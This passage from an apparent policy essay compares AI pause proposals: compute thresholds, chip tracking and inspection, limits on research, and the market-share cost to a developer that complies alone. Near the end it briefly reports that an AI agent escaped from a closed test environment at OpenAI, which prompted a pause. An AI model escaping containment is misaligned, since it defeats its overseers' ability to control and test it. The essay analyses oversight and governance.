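The upper threshold is so low that it would have been illegal to train DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24. A threshold closer to the largest known runs would catch much less than one might expect. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. These included models that advanced the frontier.

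To enforce the thresholds, coalition governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and send inspectors to the sites where they run. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed GATE assumes, a hidden cluster of 16 chips could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

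Better algorithms would undermine a fixed threshold. Even if they made training only three times as efficient each year, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that previously took 9 × 10^24, more than gpt-oss-120b needed. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. This is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to verify, since an algorithm can be developed without a factory and sent by email. They accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, carry some risk of authoritarian abuse and end the United States' lead, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

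Without restrictions on research, a pause can end abruptly. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a cap on trained models lets algorithmic progress accumulate. A developer that has spent a year at the limit, or anyone who steals its algorithms, may need only one training run to go far beyond it. Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute or, failing that, require a delay before deployment.

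### Complying alone

| Proposal | What it measures | Who checks | What a developer loses if it complies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared limits | Log-perplexity and other measures, and evidence of safeguards | Nobody named | Its place at the frontier while it waits at a threshold |
| Anthropic's delay and wait | Time | Anthropic | Six weeks on one model, and two weeks of research use of each new one |
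| Aguirre's gates | Computation for training and operation, and the mix of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Governments, partly through chips | Fully autonomous general products, but not tools |
| The agreement of Scher and colleagues | Training compute and AI research | Coalition inspectors and intelligence agencies | Nearly every new frontier model |

Even the mildest of these proposals could significantly reduce a developer's market share. On OpenRouter, a developer that stops releasing models keeps only about 13% of its share after a year. At that rate, Anthropic would lose about a fifth of its share by going six extra weeks without a new model, though it might regain some of that with its next release. That loss outweighs the benefit of postponing dangerous capabilities by two to three days, unless the extra security work is valuable in itself or other developers do the same.

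OpenAI makes the same complaint about its own pause. It stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and says this came "at a real competitive cost". In Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, but can't solve the problem alone and needs international coordination. This promise is hard for outsiders to judge because OpenAI would decide when holding back was necessary.

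A whole country that stops alone gains a little more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.
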